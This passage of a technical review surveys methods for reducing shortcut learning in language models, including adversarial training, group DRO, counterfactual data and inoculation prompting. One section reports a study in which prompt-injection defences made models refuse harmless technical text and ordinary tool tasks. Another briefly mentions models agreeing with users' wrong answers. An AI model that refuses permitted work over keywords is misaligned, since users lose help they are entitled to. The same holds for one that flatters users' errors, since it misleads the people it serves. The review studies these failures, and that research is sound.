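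Training on replaced words made the attacks less successful but reduced the models' accuracy on Yelp by up to 6.7 points. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that some replacements changed the meaning of a review but the training data kept the old label. This is consistent with Morris and colleagues' examples of word swaps that turn praise into criticism. Translating reviews into another language and back, which involves no attack on the model, protected the IMDB classifier best and did not reduce its accuracy on Yelp.

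None of these figures measures reliance on a particular shortcut. A director's name that tends to appear in positive film reviews is mostly absent from Yelp reviews, so a model that relies on it will lose useful information there but won't be misled. Measuring that reliance would require testing the model on negative reviews of the same director's films.

### Perturbing word vectors

Adversarial training that replaces words is slow because the program has to search through many combinations. Shifting the vectors that represent the words, called vector perturbation, is faster. Altinisik and colleagues needed at least about 25 hours to fine-tune BERT on IMDB with word replacement, but less than three with vector perturbation.

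Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, describe a widely used version. If $X$ stands for the vectors of all the words in a text and $\delta_t$ for the shift at step $t$, training approximately minimises

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \; \max_{\delta_t \in \mathcal{I}_t} \ell(\theta; X+\delta_t, y)\right]$$

FreeLB starts from a small random shift. At each of $K$ steps, it adjusts the shift slightly in the direction that raises the loss most. The set $\mathcal{I}_t$ contains the shifts it can reach by step $t$ without exceeding a fixed size limit. At each step it also calculates a parameter change that would lower the loss, and after the last step it applies the average of these changes. Standard adversarial training updates the parameters using only the final shift, while FreeLB uses the shifts from every step with nearly the same computation.

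FreeLB raised BERT-base's score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. Most GLUE test data resembles the training data, so the gains could come from better use of shortcuts as well as intended features.

There is some direct evidence from shifted tests. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*, used a related method called virtual adversarial training. It looks for the shift that changes the model's prediction most, whether or not the prediction was right, and penalises that change:

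$$\min_{\theta} \; \ell(\theta; X, y) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le c} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(X),\, f(X+\delta)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails. They also trained BERT on SQuAD and tested it on Jia and Liang's altered passages.

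| Model and training | MNLI | HANS | SQuAD (F1) | AddSent (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller, ordinary | 84.5 | 58.4 | 88.5 | 54.0 |
| With random shifts | 84.8 | 59.9 | 89.3 | 55.2 |
| With worst-case shifts | 85.3 | 67.7 | 89.9 | 60.6 |
| BERT, larger, ordinary | 86.3 | 67.9 | 90.9 | 59.3 |

Worst-case shifts raised accuracy on HANS by 9.3 points, nearly matching the larger BERT. Assuming each model got every entailment in HANS right, accuracy on the non-entailments rose from about 17% to 35%. The improvement on AddSent was also larger than a general gain in accuracy would explain, since the accuracy gap between ordinary and altered passages shrank from 34.5 points to 29.3. Random shifts helped much less, so searching for harmful ones seems to matter.

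However, scores on HANS vary a lot between studies. BERT models of the same size scored about ten points higher in Tu and colleagues' experiments than in Ravuru and Srivastava's, a difference as large as the improvement. Cheng and colleagues report one figure per method. They also chose the number of passes through the data separately for each model, and Tu and colleagues found that more passes alone improve accuracy on HANS. The result is promising, but it needs repeating with several runs and the same amount of training for each method.

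In a second experiment, the models had labels for only half of the training data. Ordinary BERT scored 51.5% on HANS, and the best perturbed model scored 54.3%. This fits Tu and colleagues' finding that success on HANS depends on a few hundred exceptions in MNLI. Perturbation may help a model learn from such exceptions, but the model still needs them in its training data.

*Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports less encouraging results on distractor sentences. Its best model, also trained with vector perturbations, scored highest on AddSent, but the paper attributes this largely to better performance on ordinary passages and calls the relative gains "mediocre". It concludes that the method isn't designed to resist examples that people construct with knowledge of the task.

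Vector perturbation often fails to make models resistant to changed words, though it was meant to, so such resistance probably doesn't explain the gains on HANS. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual Data Augmentation*, attacked BERT classifiers with word substitutions. Accuracy under attack was lower with FreeLB than with ordinary fine-tuning on three of four datasets, and on IMDB it fell from 31.0% to 13.7%. They point out that vectors shifted in any direction may not correspond to real words. In Altinisik and colleagues' comparison, vector perturbation also made the IMDB classifiers easier to attack.

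Developers can also combine vector perturbation with other methods. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system for judging arguments by their logic rather than their content. Adding FreeLB to the system's other debiasing methods gave a score of 57.53, the same as a penalty on inconsistent predictions, which needs less compute. The developers dropped FreeLB from their larger model because it multiplied the training time.

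### Collecting examples that fool a model

A program can only alter examples in the ways it was designed to, whereas a person can notice an unexpected weakness and write an example that exploits it. Adversarial NLI (ANLI) collected such human-written examples over three rounds. In principle, training on them could counter any shortcut that a writer finds. For example, if a model answers "contradiction" whenever the input contains "not", writers will soon produce entailments that contain "not".

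Examples written to fool a model seem to contain fewer easy cues. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests, removing the nouns reduced models' performance much more on ANLI than on MNLI. But writers can introduce new patterns while avoiding old ones. If many of them discover that numbers confuse the model, and use numbers mostly in contradictions, a model trained on their examples can learn to associate numbers with contradiction. Repeating the process against a retrained model, as ANLI did, gives writers a chance to find such patterns.

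*SMART* (2019) combined human-written examples with vector perturbation. It trained RoBERTa on ANLI together with three other datasets and reached 57.1% on ANLI, where guessing would give about 33%. The paper reports that perturbation raised accuracy over ordinary RoBERTa training by 3.4 points on the development data and 7.4 on the test data.

These scores show that ANLI remained difficult even for a model trained on it, but not whether the training reduced reliance on shortcuts. The training and test examples came from the same process, so both may reflect the writers' habits. It would be better to train one model on MNLI and another on the same total number of pairs drawn from MNLI and ANLI, then test both on HANS and on pairs in which negation does not predict contradiction.

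### Training a second network to remove a feature

The fourth procedure leaves the text unchanged and trains the main model against a second network, called the adversary. The main model turns its input into an internal representation, a list of numbers from which it predicts the label. The adversary receives some of these numbers and is trained to predict information that they should not contain. The main model is trained to predict the label while making the adversary's predictions inaccurate.

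For NLI, a natural choice is an adversary that has to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Let $h$ be the part of the model that produces the representation, $g$ the part that predicts the label and $a$ the adversary. One way to write the objective is

$$\min_{h,\,g} \; \max_{a} \; \ell\big(g(h(x)),\, y\big) - \lambda\, \ell\big(a(h(x_{\text{hyp}})),\, y\big)$$

where $x$ is the whole pair, $x_{\text{hyp}}$ is the hypothesis and $\lambda$ sets how much the adversary matters. The adversary lowers its own loss, while $h$ tries to raise it. Nobody has to list the cues, because the adversary will look for any pattern in the hypothesis that helps. A fake-news version could ask the adversary to guess whether an article is long or short.

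In 2019, Belinkov and colleagues trained models against hypothesis-only adversaries and found that the representations might be less biased, with a small drop in accuracy. In 2020, Stacey and colleagues reported that representations trained against one adversary could still contain the bias. Training against several adversaries at once reduced the bias further, and larger representations needed more adversaries.

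A feature can remain in the model's representation even when the adversary fails to predict it. The model may encode the feature in a form that this adversary can't detect but the final classifier can still use. A better check is to freeze the model after training and fit a new classifier to predict the feature from the representation. Even if that classifier succeeds, the model may not use the feature, so testing whether it affects the predictions still requires editing the input.

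Adversarial training can also remove too much. A representation that includes "not" helps the adversary predict "contradiction", so training pushes the model to remove the word from the representation, even though the model needs it to recognise some contradictions. Features that Joshi and colleagues classify as necessary but not sufficient are therefore a hard case for this method. A director's name is an easier case because the model doesn't need it for the task.

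### Why adversarial training can increase reliance

Resisting attacks can conflict with ignoring shortcuts. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) demonstrates this with a linear model that predicts a number $y$ from features $x$ with weights $\theta$. The true value of $y$ depends only on the intended features and some noise, but the unintended features correlate with the intended ones. An attacker may add any change $\delta$ of size at most $e$ to the features.

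The attacker can shift the prediction by at most $e\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, where the norm $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is a measure of the total size of the weights that depends on how the attack is limited. The worst attack pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it was already wrong, so the squared error becomes

$$\big(|y-\theta^\top x| + e\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2$$

Let $s$ be the typical size of the model's error without an attack (its standard deviation). If the features and noise follow bell curves centred on zero, the average of the squared error is $s^2$ and the average of the absolute error is $c_1 s$, with $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$. Multiplying out the square and averaging gives

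$$s^2 + 2c_1 s\, e\lVert\theta\rVert_q + e^2\lVert\theta\rVert_q^2 \;=\; c_2 s^2 + \big(c_1 s + e\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2$$

where $c_2 = 1-c_1^2 \approx 0.36$. Ordinary training minimises only $s^2$. Adversarial training also penalises large weights, and a model can sometimes reduce that penalty by sharing the work between an intended feature and an unintended one.

Suppose there is one feature of each kind, both with variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The true weights are 1 and 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and $e = 1$. An $\ell_2$ attack limits the total distance moved across both features, and the relevant norm is $\sqrt{\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2}$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack limits the change to each feature separately, and the relevant norm is $|\theta_1|+|\theta_2|$.

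| Weights (intended, unintended) | Loss without attack | Loss under $\ell_2$ attack | Loss under $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.06 | 0.84 | 1.45 |
| (0.44, 0.31) | 0.11 | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| (0.47, 0) | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Under the $\ell_2$ attack, splitting the weight equally between the two features gives a lower loss than using the intended feature alone. The attacker must divide a fixed budget between two features, so the norm of the weights falls from 1 to 0.71, which outweighs the slightly larger error. Smaller weights than those in the first two rows reduce the loss further. The minimum is at about (0.44, 0.31), so the model still relies on the unintended feature.

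An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change both features by the full amount at once, so splitting the weight between them doesn't reduce the norm. The best weights are then about (0.47, 0), and the model ignores the unintended feature. This result depends on the scale of the features. If the unintended feature's values were three times as large, the model could make the same predictions with a third of the weight on it. The loss under an $\ell_\infty$ attack for the equivalent of (0.5, 0.5) would fall from 1.45 to 0.77, and splitting the weight would again be better than (1, 0). Weight decay had the same effect in the earlier example with two correlated features.

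Moayeri and colleagues then compared twenty adversarially trained image networks, ten trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and ten against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with ordinary networks of the same design. On one set of test images, they replaced each background with one from the same class or from a random class. Accuracy depended more on the background in nine of the $\ell_2$ networks and five of the $\ell_\infty$ networks than in the ordinary ones. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms for the $\ell_2$ network trained against the strongest attacks and by 9.7% for the ordinary one.

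They trained a new last layer on each frozen network and found a similar pattern with the waterbird photographs. The accuracy gap between typical and atypical backgrounds was wider in all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks than in the ordinary ones. Adversarially trained networks were also disproportionately inaccurate on photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. Blurred or noisy images, which leave the link between object and background intact, did not cause this disproportionate loss of accuracy.

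These results fit Ilyas and colleagues' distinction between robust and non-robust features. A small change to an image can't easily make its background look like a different one, so backgrounds become relatively more useful when adversarial training stops a network from using fainter patterns. In Shah and colleagues' experiments too, adversarial training spread networks' reliance over several simple features.

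### When perturbations reduce reliance

The conflict isn't inevitable. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied classification with one intended and one unintended feature. They varied how often the unintended feature agreed with the label and how separable each feature was (the distance between the two classes relative to the spread within each). To simplify the mathematics, they trained a linear classifier on clean data, used it to calculate perturbations, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then compared the two classifiers on test data in which the unintended feature no longer helped predict the label.

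Both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations reduced accuracy on this test when the correlation was strong and the unintended feature was easier to separate than the intended one. But $\ell_\infty$ perturbations improved accuracy when the correlation was moderate, over a wide range of separability, and also when the correlation was strong but the intended feature was easier to separate.

To illustrate the second situation, suppose the intended feature averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, while the unintended feature averages +1 and −1, with the same spread. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.5 moves both features towards the wrong class, leaving averages of ±1.5 and ±0.5. The intended feature loses a quarter of its signal and the unintended feature loses half, so adversarial training should favour the intended feature. If the unintended feature had the larger averages, adversarial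 training should favour that feature instead.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they updated the perturbations at every training step, as standard adversarial training does. All their experiments used linear models and artificial data with two features. They acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real data, so a developer can't yet use the result to predict whether adversarial training will help a particular model.

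### Applying these results to text

Neither analysis transfers directly to a language model, but both suggest which attacks could encourage shortcuts. FreeLB limits the total size of the shift across the whole text, much like the $\ell_2$ attack. A model could therefore become more robust by relying a little on many words, some of which may be unintended cues. The same applies to attacks that can replace only a few words. An attacker who can replace every word, as in Jia and colleagues' 2019 work on certified robustness, is closer to the $\ell_\infty$ case, where relying on many words gives less protection.

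There are also shortcuts that an attacker can't change. Suppose that, in a fake-news classifier, the words about an article's claims predict the correct label 97% of the time, but only 80% after the worst replacements the attack allows. The article's length predicts it 94% of the time with or without the attack, because replacing words doesn't change the length. A classifier trained normally would rely more on the claims, but adversarial training would make it rely more on length. These numbers are invented, but the same could happen with any shortcut that predicts the label better under attack than the intended feature does.

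The evidence from text doesn't settle whether this happens in practice. Cheng and colleagues found evidence against it, since vector perturbation improved accuracy on HANS, a test of a known shortcut. The lower accuracy on Yelp after training with replaced words might come from greater reliance on cues specific to film reviews, but wrong labels could also explain it. A direct test would train fake-news classifiers with and without word replacement, on data in which length predicts the label, and then measure how much each classifier's predictions change when someone pads or shortens an article.

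### A defence that taught a shortcut

Developers now also use adversarial training to protect language models that read outside text, such as emails and web pages. Attackers can hide instructions in this text, an attack called prompt injection. Developers fine-tune models on harmless and malicious examples to follow the user and ignore the hidden instructions. This method also adds altered texts to the training data, and it carries the same danger that Jia and Liang found, that the model may learn to recognise the training attacks by superficial features.

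Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested two of these defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on two small open models. They collected 61 harmless technical texts that use words common in attacks, such as "bypass" and "override", in their ordinary technical sense. They also gave the models 97 harmless tasks that required tools and recorded the first action, before the models read any outside text.

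| Model | Harmless technical text refused | Ordinary task refused at first step | Unusable first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| with StruQ | 70.5% | 8.2% | 69.1% |
| with SecAlign | 24.6% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| with StruQ | 54.5% | 5.2% | 71.1% |
| with SecAlign | 36.1% | 46.4% | 0% |

Li and Zhao conclude that the defences taught the models to react to keywords instead of recognising threats. The evidence is stronger for StruQ, whose models refused the technical text far more often than ordinary tasks. The SecAlign models refused ordinary tasks even more often than the technical text, so they may just have become more inclined to refuse in general. Researchers could test the two explanations by replacing "override" with "change" in the same text and checking whether the refusals stop.

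A third defence, Meta SecAlign, avoided the problem. It applies the same kind of preference training as SecAlign to Llama 3.1 8B and adds a separate role for outside text. It refused harmless text 0.2% of the time and produced a valid first action on 94.8% of the tasks. The refusal rate isn't strictly comparable with the others because it must come from a larger set of texts, as one refusal in 61 would already be 1.6%. The task result is comparable and suggests that a model can learn to resist malicious instructions without losing its ability to carry out ordinary ones.

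## Training methods aimed at shortcuts

Researchers developed fine-tuning, dropout and adversarial training for other purposes, and they reduce reliance on shortcuts only in some circumstances. Methods designed to reduce that reliance ought to do better. These methods differ mainly in what a developer has to know beforehand. Some need a description of the shortcut, while others search the training data for examples on which a shortcut fails.

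### Training alongside a shortcut-only model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, start by training a simple model that can use only the shortcut. For word overlap in NLI, this was a linear classifier that received five measures of how closely the hypothesis matched the premise's words. They then train the main model in combination with it. If $b(y)$ is the shortcut-only model's probability for label $y$ and $p(y)$ is the main model's, the combined probability is

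$$\hat{p}(y) = \frac{p(y)\, b(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\, b(y')}$$

Training lowers the loss of $\hat{p}$ but adjusts only the main model, which then works alone at test time.

In the news articles, length points to the right label 94 times in 100, so the shortcut-only model gives a probability of 0.94 to the label that length predicts. If the main model gives both labels 0.5, the combined probability is also 0.94 and the average loss is 0.23. If the main model learns the length rule as well, the combination counts the same evidence twice. The combined probability rises to 0.996, and the average loss rises to 0.33 because the loss is much larger on the six articles in 100 where length points to the wrong label. Training therefore pushes the main model away from using length. On a long fake article, where length points to the wrong label, the main model has to give "fake" a probability of 0.993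 before the combined probability reaches 0.9, so it must find strong evidence elsewhere in the text.

A simpler alternative gives each training example a weight of $1-b(y)$, where $y$ is its correct label. The 94 ordinary articles get a weight of 0.06 each and the six exceptions get 0.94 each. Both groups then have a total weight of 5.64, so length no longer predicts the label. Reweighting only works if the data contain exceptions. Clark and colleagues planted a token in MNLI that almost always ruled out one of the three labels. The shortcut-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights were nearly equal. When the token became random at test time, reweighting scored 70.4%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training and 77.3% for the product.

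The product also has a weakness, because it assumes that, among examples with the same label, the shortcut is unrelated to the rest of the input. When Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding a second token that showed when the shortcut was unreliable, the main model learned to cancel out the shortcut-only model. It gave only 22.5% to the label that the random token suggested, compared with the 33% expected if it had ignored the token. Clark and colleagues then added a learned weight that can reduce the shortcut-only model's influence on individual examples. This raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained with random tokens.

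The results on natural data were less clear. This table gives BERT's average accuracy, with the range of HANS scores from Clark and colleagues' code page.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | Lowest and highest HANS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 62.4% | 58.0–66.0% |
| Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% | 62.5–74.5% |
| Product | 83.0% | 67.9% | 60.6–71.5% |
| Product with learned weight | 84.3% | 64.0% | 57.5–68.0% |

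Reweighting and the product improved the average by six or seven points, but the worst reweighted model did no better than an average model trained the ordinary way. A developer who trains a single model therefore can't count on the improvement.

One experiment also allows a direct comparison with adversarial training that uses a second network. The task was to answer questions about pictures, and the most common answers differed between training and testing. For "What sport" questions, for example, the most common answer was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Ordinary training scored 39.2%, and two earlier methods that used a second network scored 41.2% and 42.3%. The plain product scored 39.9%, and the version with a learned weight scored 48.7%. Adding a penalty that kept the model from ignoring the shortcut-only part raised this to 52.1%, although Clark and colleagues chose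 the penalty's strength using the test set.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, needs to know which group each training example belongs to. Sagawa and colleagues divided MNLI into six groups by label and negation and replaced the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

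where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Suppose that 1% of the examples have an average loss of 3 and the rest have 0.1. Cutting the small group's loss to 1 lowers the ordinary average by only 0.02, but it lowers the group DRO objective by 2.

Without early stopping, group DRO hardly helped. BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI was 66.4%, compared with 65.7% after ordinary training. The model correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group, so no group had much loss left to reduce. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% with ordinary training. Average accuracy was 81.4% with group DRO and 82.8% with ordinary training.

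Early stopping therefore helped only when the training objective gave the minority examples enough importance. Strong weight decay had a similar effect on the waterbird photographs, where worst-group accuracy was 84.6% with group DRO and 21.3% without it. Strong weight decay did not help BERT on MNLI.

### Asking people to change the label

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to edit film reviews so that negative ones became positive and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. The workers had to understand the task but did not need to know the shortcut. A horror film remains a horror film after the edit, so its genre appears once with each label and no longer predicts either. One worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", treating the written score as part of the sentiment.

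The researchers trained an older type of network, a Bi-LSTM, on the original reviews, the edited ones or both.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

In the second row, a model trained only on edited reviews did badly on the originals, so the edits seem to contain shortcuts of their own. Training on both probably works because the two sets of correlations oppose each other. The combined set was also twice as large, which may explain the small gain on the originals. BERT did better on the edited reviews, but on NLI it lost more than 30 points when trained on original pairs and tested on pairs with edited premises.

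Editing also removed the cues in NLI hypotheses. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis was about 69% accurate on the original pairs, but barely beat guessing when Kaushik and colleagues trained it on the combined data. Each review took about five minutes and cost $0.65 to edit. The method is expensive at scale, and the whole study cost $10,778 for a few thousand reviews and sentence pairs.

### Finding the exceptions automatically

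A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can use an ordinary model's errors, like forgettable examples, to help find the exceptions to it. Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, use the errors differently. They train a small version of BERT and treat every training example that it misclassifies as a minority example. For each majority example $x_i$, the method picks a random minority example $x_j$ with the same label and mixes the main model's internal representations of the two:

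$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\, h(x_i) + \lambda\, h(x_j)$$

Here $h$ is the part of the model that produces the representation, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. Suppose one number in the representation encodes the shortcut and is +1 for the majority example and −1 for the minority example. Another number encodes the intended feature and is +1 for both. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the shortcut's value falls to 0.5 and the intended feature's stays at 1, so the model can lower its loss more easily by using the intended feature.

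Korakakis and colleagues compared this with several older methods, using the smaller BERT and averaging results over five training runs. HANS and PAWS are the shifted tests for MNLI and QQP, respectively. The last column gives accuracy on the minority examples in CivilComments.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | CivilComments, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9 | 62.4 | 90.2 | 33.8 | 63.5 |
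| Product with shortcut-only model | 83.8 | 69.7 | 89.1 | 51.3 | 69.6 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 | 72.5 | 89.5 | 52.9 | 69.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | 84.4 | 72.3 | 89.4 | 53.5 | 69.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1 | 71.8 | 89.3 | 52.5 | 69.9 |
| InterpoLated Learning | 84.6 | 75.6 | 89.8 | 56.9 | 73.9 |

All the targeted methods improved on ordinary training, and InterpoLated Learning did best on every shifted test. However, its 56.9% on PAWS is only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Using a larger model gave most of the same benefit on HANS, where the larger BERT scored 73.8% with ordinary training, but not on PAWS, where it scored only 42.9%. InterpoLated Learning also improved the larger BERT, to 78.2% on HANS and 59.4% on PAWS, and it helped a model with 3 billion parameters.

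These gains on HANS range from 7 to 13 points. Cheng and colleagues gained 9 points by perturbing word vectors, without any knowledge of the shortcut. It is still unclear how much better targeted methods are than the best form of adversarial training, because Cheng and colleagues started from a lower score and Korakakis and colleagues did not test vector perturbation.

Some of the evidence for InterpoLated Learning is also weaker than it looks. The small model misclassified about 95% of the known minority examples in MNLI, but that figure doesn't measure how many other examples it misclassified, such as difficult or wrongly labelled ones. In a test with 5% wrong labels, InterpoLated Learning scored 64.8% on MNLI and ordinary training scored 41.8%. It would be extraordinary for so few wrong labels to lower BERT's score under ordinary training by 43 points, so this result needs repeating before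 anyone relies on it.

Another approach targets suspicious words instead of suspicious examples. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, hide the words that most influence an ordinary model's prediction and penalise the new model if its prediction changes. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.6% with no loss on MNLI, but accuracy on PAWS reached only 41.8%. Pairs in PAWS often differ only in word order, and hiding a few words does little to make a model compare it. The most influential word may also be the right one to use, as in Li and colleagues' example of "excellent" in a film review. They reduce the risk of hiding useful words by hiding words more often in examples where those words alone give a confident prediction.

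### Requesting the shortcut during training

Inoculation prompting relies on large language models' ability to follow instructions. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, and leaves it out when using the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct with restaurant reviews. The model had to rate each review's sentiment from 0 to 4, given the review and a list of the subjects it mentioned, such as food or ambiance.

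In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all other reviews had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. One inoculation prompt was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best of six such prompts recovered most of the accuracy the model lost by training on the skewed data. Even the worst did substantially better than ordinary training followed by an instruction at test time not to use the shortcut. These results are averages over at least ten training runs. Instructions that named the wrong subject, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come simply from changing the prompt.

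Reweighting could not have removed the link between ambiance and high ratings, because the training data contained no exceptions to give more weight to. Inoculation could still work because the original model already had some ability to judge sentiment, and the instruction accounted for the shortcut.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper on the same idea, suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. This resembles Clark and colleagues' product, where the shortcut-only model has already accounted for the shortcut and the main model gains nothing by learning it. Wichers and colleagues sketch the effect in a formula. Let $r_0$ be how often the original model shows the behaviour without the instruction, $r_s$ how often it does so with the instruction, and $r^*$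 how often the training data show it. After training with the instruction, the rate without the instruction is roughly

$$r_0 + k\,(r^* - r_s)$$

where $k$ measures how well the effect of training carries over to prompts without the instruction. It was usually close to 1 in a small separate experiment. Suppose that $r_0$ is 10%, $r^*$ is 100% and $k$ is 1. Ordinary training raises the rate to 100%. If the instruction already produces the behaviour 90% of the time, training with it raises the rate only to 20%.

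The formula implies that the best instructions are those that bring out the behaviour most strongly before training. In the restaurant experiment, the correlation between this strength and accuracy after training was 0.90. The formula also explains how the method can go wrong. When the researchers tried to teach a model empathy but not playfulness, asking for playful answers also prevented it from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

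Inoculation does not remove the shortcut completely. When Wichers and colleagues put the request back at test time, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than a model trained without inoculation did. Small changes in the wording of the request can also affect how well inoculation works. In an experiment on models agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". The developer also has to know the unwanted behaviour well enough to describe it.

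### Changing the input at test time

A user who can't retrain a model can change the shortcut in each input and average the predictions. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the shortcut was a stated opinion such as "I think this solution is correct". In the other, it decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was the person's gender. Another language model rewrote each biography to switch the person's gender.

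In its simplest form, the method gives every version equal weight. Suppose the job description in a biography implies a 0.7 probability of "attorney", and that 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of the paralegals are women. A model that combines the job description with gender will give "attorney" a probability of 0.98 for the male version and 0.11 for the female one. The average is 0.54 whichever version the user started with. If the job description instead implies a probability of 0.3, the average is 0.46. The averages rank the two biographies correctly, but both are too close to 0.5.

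Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data with a shortcut of this strength, then reversed the correlation in the test data. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of one class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example of the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and values near zero mean the ranking is almost completely backwards.

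| Model | Maths | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on skewed data | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| The same model, averaged over edited inputs | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.79 | 0.95 |

Averaging did as well as balanced training on occupations but not on maths. Its probabilities were also less reliable, with an average calibration error of about 0.15 on both tasks, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for balanced training. These models learned to predict only the label. When models were also fine-tuned to predict the words of the input, a version of averaging that set its weights automatically scored 0.73 on maths, slightly above the 0.69 for balanced training.

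Without any fine-tuning, averaging also raised AUROC on the same maths data, from 0.11 to 0.61. But Matton and colleagues assume that the user knows the shortcut and all its possible values. Opinions and gender are fairly easy to edit, but it is much harder to change an article's length without changing its content.

### What remains in the model

A model can do better on a shifted test even though it still represents the shortcut internally. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), Mendelson and Belinkov used probes to read a shortcut from a model's internal values and found that it could be easier to read after the model was trained against it.

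Korakakis and colleagues repeated this kind of test on MNLI, using a score that rises as a feature becomes easier to read. For word overlap, the score was 2.9 after ordinary training, 3.1 after group DRO, and 3.9 after both the product method and Just Train Twice. The last two methods have identical scores and error margins for all three shortcuts tested, which may be a copying mistake. InterpoLated Learning scored 2.7, which is not a clear improvement on ordinary training because both figures have an error margin of 0.3.

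A probe can detect features that don't affect a model's predictions, and a model might even need to detect word overlap to treat those pairs more carefully. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) therefore measured the predictions directly. The study built six tasks, each with two planted shortcuts, and trained BERT to avoid only one of the two. The other represented a shortcut the developer hadn't noticed.

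Reweighting and the product both reduced the share of predictions that agreed with the targeted shortcut from at least 85% to about 50%, the level expected if the model ignored the shortcut. The table shows, for four of the tasks, how often predictions agreed with the hidden shortcut and how accurate they were on examples with neither shortcut.

| Task | Agreement with hidden shortcut: ordinary / reweighting / product | Accuracy: ordinary / reweighting / product |
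|---|---|---|
| Which of two numbers is greater | 53 / 59 / 60% | 95 / 94 / 94% |
| Statements with "and" and "or" | 64 / 90 / 75% | 100 / 100 / 94% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75 / 100 / 100% | 68 / 67 / 70% |
| Pronouns that require common sense | 73 / 100 / 100% | 50 / 51 / 51% |

In all six tasks, both methods made the model rely more on the hidden shortcut. The effect was smallest when BERT compared two numbers. On the pronoun task, which BERT couldn't learn at all, its predictions followed the hidden shortcut every time. But being able to learn a task did not reliably prevent this reliance. BERT judged every statement with "and" and "or" correctly when neither shortcut was present, yet reweighting still raised its agreement with the hidden shortcut from 64% to 90%. This fits how both methods work. They remove the reward for using one feature, so the model learns whichever remaining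 feature lowers the loss most easily. Ravichander and colleagues found the same shift with DeBERTa-large. Confidence regularisation, which makes a model less certain about examples that the shortcut can solve, caused a smaller shift on most tasks.

Another experiment on the pronoun task included only the targeted shortcut. Removing it left accuracy at about 50%, because BERT couldn't solve the task without a shortcut. Targeted methods can't give a model an ability that it lacks and can't learn from the data.

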